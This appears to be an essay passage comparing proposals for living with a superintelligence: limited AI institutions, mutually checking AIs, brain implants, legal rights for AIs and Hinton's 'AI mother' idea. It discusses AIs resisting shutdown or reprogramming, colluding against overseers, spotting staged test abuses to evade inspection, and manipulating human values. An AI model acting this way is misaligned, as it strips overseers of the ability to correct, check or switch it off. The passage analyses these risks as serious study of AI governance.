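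If people give a superintelligence a role in government, they could limit its job and hold it accountable. Rost tests this idea on a fairly favourable case. The AI has a narrow task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and existing governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend, replace or abolish it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. The AI also at least tries to follow its mandate. Rost judges this arrangement on six dimensions and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails on any one of them.

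| Dimension | What it asks | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is open to dispute |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new theory |
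| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better design might repair it |
| Institutional resilience | Can everything else carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might repair it |

The failure on subsidiarity comes from the AI's success, because legislatures would want to give more work to an AI that did its first job well. In a crisis, people would tolerate it exceeding its mandate and might approve this afterwards. The boundaries between policy areas are also vague, so there would usually be some argument for expanding its role. Rost thinks independent review could enforce the boundaries. The failure on resilience comes from relying on a single machine, and he thinks several AIs that checked one another might solve it.

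The two failures that need new theory come from the gap in ability itself. On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning from reasoning that is too hard to follow. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a program called COMPAS when sentencing, with warnings about its limitations, although its developer kept the method secret. Publishing the method would have ended the secrecy. But if a superintelligence's reasoning went beyond what human minds can follow, no published version would let citizens assess it. Non-domination needs new theory because, as Rost points out, Pettit didn't design his theory for so large a gap in ability.

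He also expects checks that normally back one another up to fail together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question or replace its governor. With a superintelligence, published reasons, questioning and penalties would all depend on the overseers' ability to judge how well it was doing.

This seems too pessimistic about penalties. A legislature can let an AI's mandate lapse without understanding the AI, provided people still control the machines it runs on. Rost's Roman example shows why that condition matters. The Romans made Cincinnatus dictator in 458 BC, with a legal limit of six months, and he resigned after sixteen days, but he lived among people who could have punished him for staying on.

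One objection is that Rost's result depends on judging an AI by democratic theories that assume people can understand whoever governs them. He replies that the same framework gives mixed results for courts, central banks and other existing institutions. This shows that the test isn't biased against every unelected body. Still, the two deepest failures follow almost directly from his assumption that the AI is far more capable than its overseers. He sensibly concludes that an AI should be confined to areas where people can judge the results even if they can't follow the reasoning.

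Institutions like these aim mainly at freedom from domination. They also support equal regard if everyone can challenge a decision on the same terms. They would be failing if the mandate grew and never shrank, or if the overseers came to rely on the AI's own analysis to judge its performance.

### Several AIs that check one another

People too weak to restrain a superintelligence themselves might use other AIs to restrain it. Two AIs could inspect a third one's plans, or each AI could run a different part of the economy so that none could seize all of it. Gheaus's work on parents supports this approach, since a child with several independent carers is less at the mercy of any one of them.

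The protection depends on the AIs having different weaknesses. Suppose three AI inspectors each miss 10% of abuses. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one abuse in a thousand. If half of each inspector's mistakes come from a blind spot they share, all three will miss about one in twenty. AIs trained on similar data could easily share a blind spot, and copies of the same model almost certainly would.

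Rival AIs might also combine against people on purpose. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria, which distrusted one another, kept a balance among themselves by dividing up Poland until none was left. Rivalry protected Belgium somewhat better. The great powers guaranteed its neutrality in 1839, and Britain went to war when Germany invaded in 1914, but most of the country still spent four years under occupation. People would be safest if each AI stood to lose whenever another gained power over them, as Britain did when Germany reached the Channel coast.

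Under Lovett and Pettit's test, a group dominates people once its members can act as a team, and AIs could form a team much faster than human conspirators can. Even if the AIs never formed one, people would be protected but not free unless they themselves could choose and dismiss the AIs.

Messages between the AIs that people couldn't interpret would be worrying. A lack of reported abuses would be less informative, because there would also be none to report if the AIs were honest. People could stage some abuses and count how many the inspectors reported, although a superintelligence might recognise the staged abuses and report only those.

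### Raising human ability

Elon Musk proposes closing the gap by enhancing people. At the Code Conference in 2016, he said that even a benign superintelligence would leave people so far behind that they would be like pets, and that he didn't love the idea of being a house cat. He suggested adding a layer of AI to the brain, and he co-founded Neuralink that year to develop implants. Part of his reasoning is that people take in a great deal through their eyes but can send information to a computer only as fast as they can type or speak.

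*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also mentions brain interfaces as one way people might keep up with AI and still have skills worth selling to it.

A faster connection may not help much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits per second, although the senses gather about a billion. They predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about the same 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. Implants have let some paralysed people control a computer, but that restores an ability most people have rather than giving them a superhuman one.

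A deeper merger, in which software did some of the thinking, might overcome this limit, but it would then be less clear who was in charge. For some years, a good chess player working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but as programs improved, the human had less and less to add. A merged person could likewise end up as a superintelligence with a human brain attached, and the brain might have almost no control.

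If merging worked, the people who merged could dominate those who couldn't afford an implant or didn't want one. People without implants would then be subordinate to other humans instead of an AI. Kolodny's objection to standing below another person would apply in full to that arrangement, whereas it may not apply to standing below an AI. Many people would probably merge just to keep their jobs.

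People who merged with AI would also depend on whoever maintained their implants. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that Second Sight had stopped supporting the retinal implants it had sold to more than 350 blind people. If an implant affected what its user wanted, its maker would have more power over her than any employer does. A useful test of Musk's plan would be whether merged people could switch off the artificial part for a month and still stand by the decisions they had made with it. The plan would have failed if hardly anyone dared to try.

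### Legal rights and duties for AIs

Another approach is to give AIs something to lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that present law pushes people and capable AIs towards conflict. An AI is its developer's property, and a developer whose AI has the wrong goals will want to reprogram it or switch it off. This gives the AI a reason to resist and people a reason to act first.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose each side gets 5 if they leave each other alone and 2 if both attack. A side that attacks while the other stays peaceful gets 7, and the other gets nothing. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 2, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the law lets them trade, which raises the value of mutual peace to 10 each. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 7, so peace becomes the best reply to peace. Attacking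 is still the best reply to an attack, so a side does better to stay peaceful only if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do the same.

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They don't think a right not to be switched off would be enough, because people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AIs became more capable. They would withhold rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy, since an AI that could copy itself freely or build up its abilities in secret would soon upset the balance of power between AIs and people. AIs would also have duties, such as keeping records of how they used their computing power and not buying weapons or political influence. A court could fine an AI that had money or bar it from some kinds of business, but it would have little to threaten an AI with if the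 AI expected its owner to shut it down anyway.

This proposal aims most directly at fair exchange, but it has the same weakness as any bargain with a much stronger party. In the example, an AI that could get a payoff of 11 by attacking a peaceful partner would attack no matter what people did. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights can't restrain an AI that could win with almost no losses and had no use for trade. If the first AI that people considered for rights were that strong, they say, "We are dead either way." They also accept that a moderately powerful AI might use its rights to become that strong, which is why they want the duties.

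Salib and Goldstein expect the incentives for peace to last longer than most people think, because war is wasteful. In one of their examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better to keep the peace and split the 20% it saves. But the peace may not be fair. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% from war and people could expect 4%, so a deal that gave people only 5% would still be better for both sides than fighting. People could improve their terms by ensuring that the AI would lose more if it attacked. Salib and Goldstein sketch one way to do this, an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips.

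Other supporters of AI rights add that an AI with lawful ways to pursue its goals has less reason to hide them. Critics reply that whatever the law allows, some AIs will want things it forbids. An AI that is allowed to own a factory could still do better by also secretly poisoning its rivals. Supporters answer that people also want different things and mostly live in peace, because they seldom gain from cheating. That is true of people, but partly because of the police and most people's reluctance to cheat even when they could get away with it. A superintelligence might have little to fear from the police and might not share that reluctance.

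Alexander and Simon argue that an AI could have rights and still have an off switch. They say Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and the physicist Max Tegmark have all worried that rights would rule one out. They reply that American law already allows the state to restrict people's liberty to protect others, for example through quarantine or detention before trial. Suspending an AI and storing its data would be similar, because people could start it again later. Deleting it would be much harder to justify if the law recognised it as a natural person, like a human being. An AI with only a company's rights wouldn't pose this problem, since a state can dissolve a company.

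Their argument shows that people could have the right to suspend an AI, but not that they would be able to. The proposal in *Against Coercion* (2026) would make suspending one harder. Under it, an AI would own the computing resources it needs to exist and its weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves), and this ownership would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. If an AI owned the machines it ran on, people would have given up what may be their last means of restraining it.

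Some writers want people to change their values as well as their laws. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, thinks the exploitation of increasingly capable machines echoes colonialism, and that humanity should align itself with AI's needs. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, expect a superintelligence to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They want people and AIs to work out shared values. People would respect AIs' privacy and adapt their laws, while AIs would protect people's safety and accept constraints. Developers would give AI empathy and a sense of self while they could still control it, much as adults teach a child. People would still make the final decisions.

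This proposal does the most of any to promote equal regard, but the two sides would not have equal influence. A superintelligence could persuade people far more easily than they could persuade it, so the shared values might be mostly its own. People might then be content only because their preferences had adapted. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could use its understanding of minds to deceive and manipulate. They also say that nothing guarantees harmony, and that a failure on either side would ruin the effort.

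If legal rights were failing to protect people, the signs would be mostly economic. People would earn less and less from trading with AIs, and fines would stop changing what AIs did. It would be harder to tell whether co-alignment was failing, but one sign would be that human values kept moving towards the AI's while the AI's values hardly moved.

### Care instead of equality

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has made a proposal that gives up on equality. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that smart AI agents would quickly acquire the goals of staying alive and gaining more control. Fortune (2025) reported that he wants developers to make AI care for people as a mother cares for her baby, instead of trying to dominate it. According to Entrepreneur, he called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model" of a more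 intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

A baby influences its mother when it cries and she gets up. But it can't stop her from moving house or leaving it with a stranger, so it has no control over her in Pettit's sense. Hinton seems to accept this. According to TechCentral.ie, he prefers a mother to an assistant as the model because "you can't fire your mother".

Hinton's idea is attractive because an AI's care might protect people even when they were too weak to threaten it and had nothing useful to trade. Luck would probably not object if the AI were the right kind of agent. Gheaus's defence of parental power helps Hinton less, because it applies to children, who grow up. Supporters of the comparison with parents say that good parents want their children to become independent, so they let them make mistakes and help them less as they learn. A superintelligence could do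 the same, but people might never catch up with it, and remaining children permanently would be very like living as a pet.

TechCentral.ie objects that the proposal is sexist, though perhaps not intentionally. Hinton could meet much of this objection by referring to parents instead, since his argument doesn't require the carer to be female. But parents are not always reliable. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy describes how mothers in many societies have abandoned infants they lacked the means to raise. Parents also put their own children first. An AI that put its users first in the same way might help them at other people's expense. An AI devoted to everyone would have to settle disputes between people, who could not appeal against its decisions.

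Entrepreneur reports that Hinton doesn't know how to build such an AI, although he considers it vital for researchers to try. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would care for people as its parents, and their doubts apply equally to an AI meant to be the parent. If someone built an AI mother, people should watch whether they were making more of their own decisions over the years. An AI that kept finding reasons to delay that change would be treating them as pets, however much it loved them.

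### Comparing the proposals

Several of these ideas would work better together. For example, a delay could give researchers time to develop a Scientist AI. Alexander and Simon suggest that such a system could carry out the safety reviews that determine whether an AI with rights stays suspended. The table gives rough judgements of what each proposal would do for people if it worked about as well as its supporters hope.

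| Proposal | Equal moral status | Freedom from domination | Fair exchange | Equal regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not building a superintelligence, or delaying it | No AI to challenge it | Yes, as far as AI is concerned | As now | As now |
| Scientist AI | No challenge from a system without goals | Yes from the AI, but not from its owners | Does not arise, since the AI wants nothing | Threatened only by its owners |
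| Answerable institutions | Some protection through law | Partial, while people can enforce the limits | Little effect | Some, if everyone can challenge decisions |
| Several AIs | Little effect | Partial, and lost if the AIs combine | Better, if the AIs compete for what people offer | Little effect |
| Brain interfaces or merging | Open to dispute if merged people claim a higher status | Perhaps for those who merge, worse for the rest | Perhaps for those who merge, worse for the rest | Worse between merged and unmerged people |
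| Rights and duties for AIs | Respect in both directions | Only while people can enforce the law | Yes, while people have something to sell | Yes, if the AIs return the respect |
| Maternal care | Probably respected, as a baby's is | No | No, since care is not a trade | Equal concern without equal authority |
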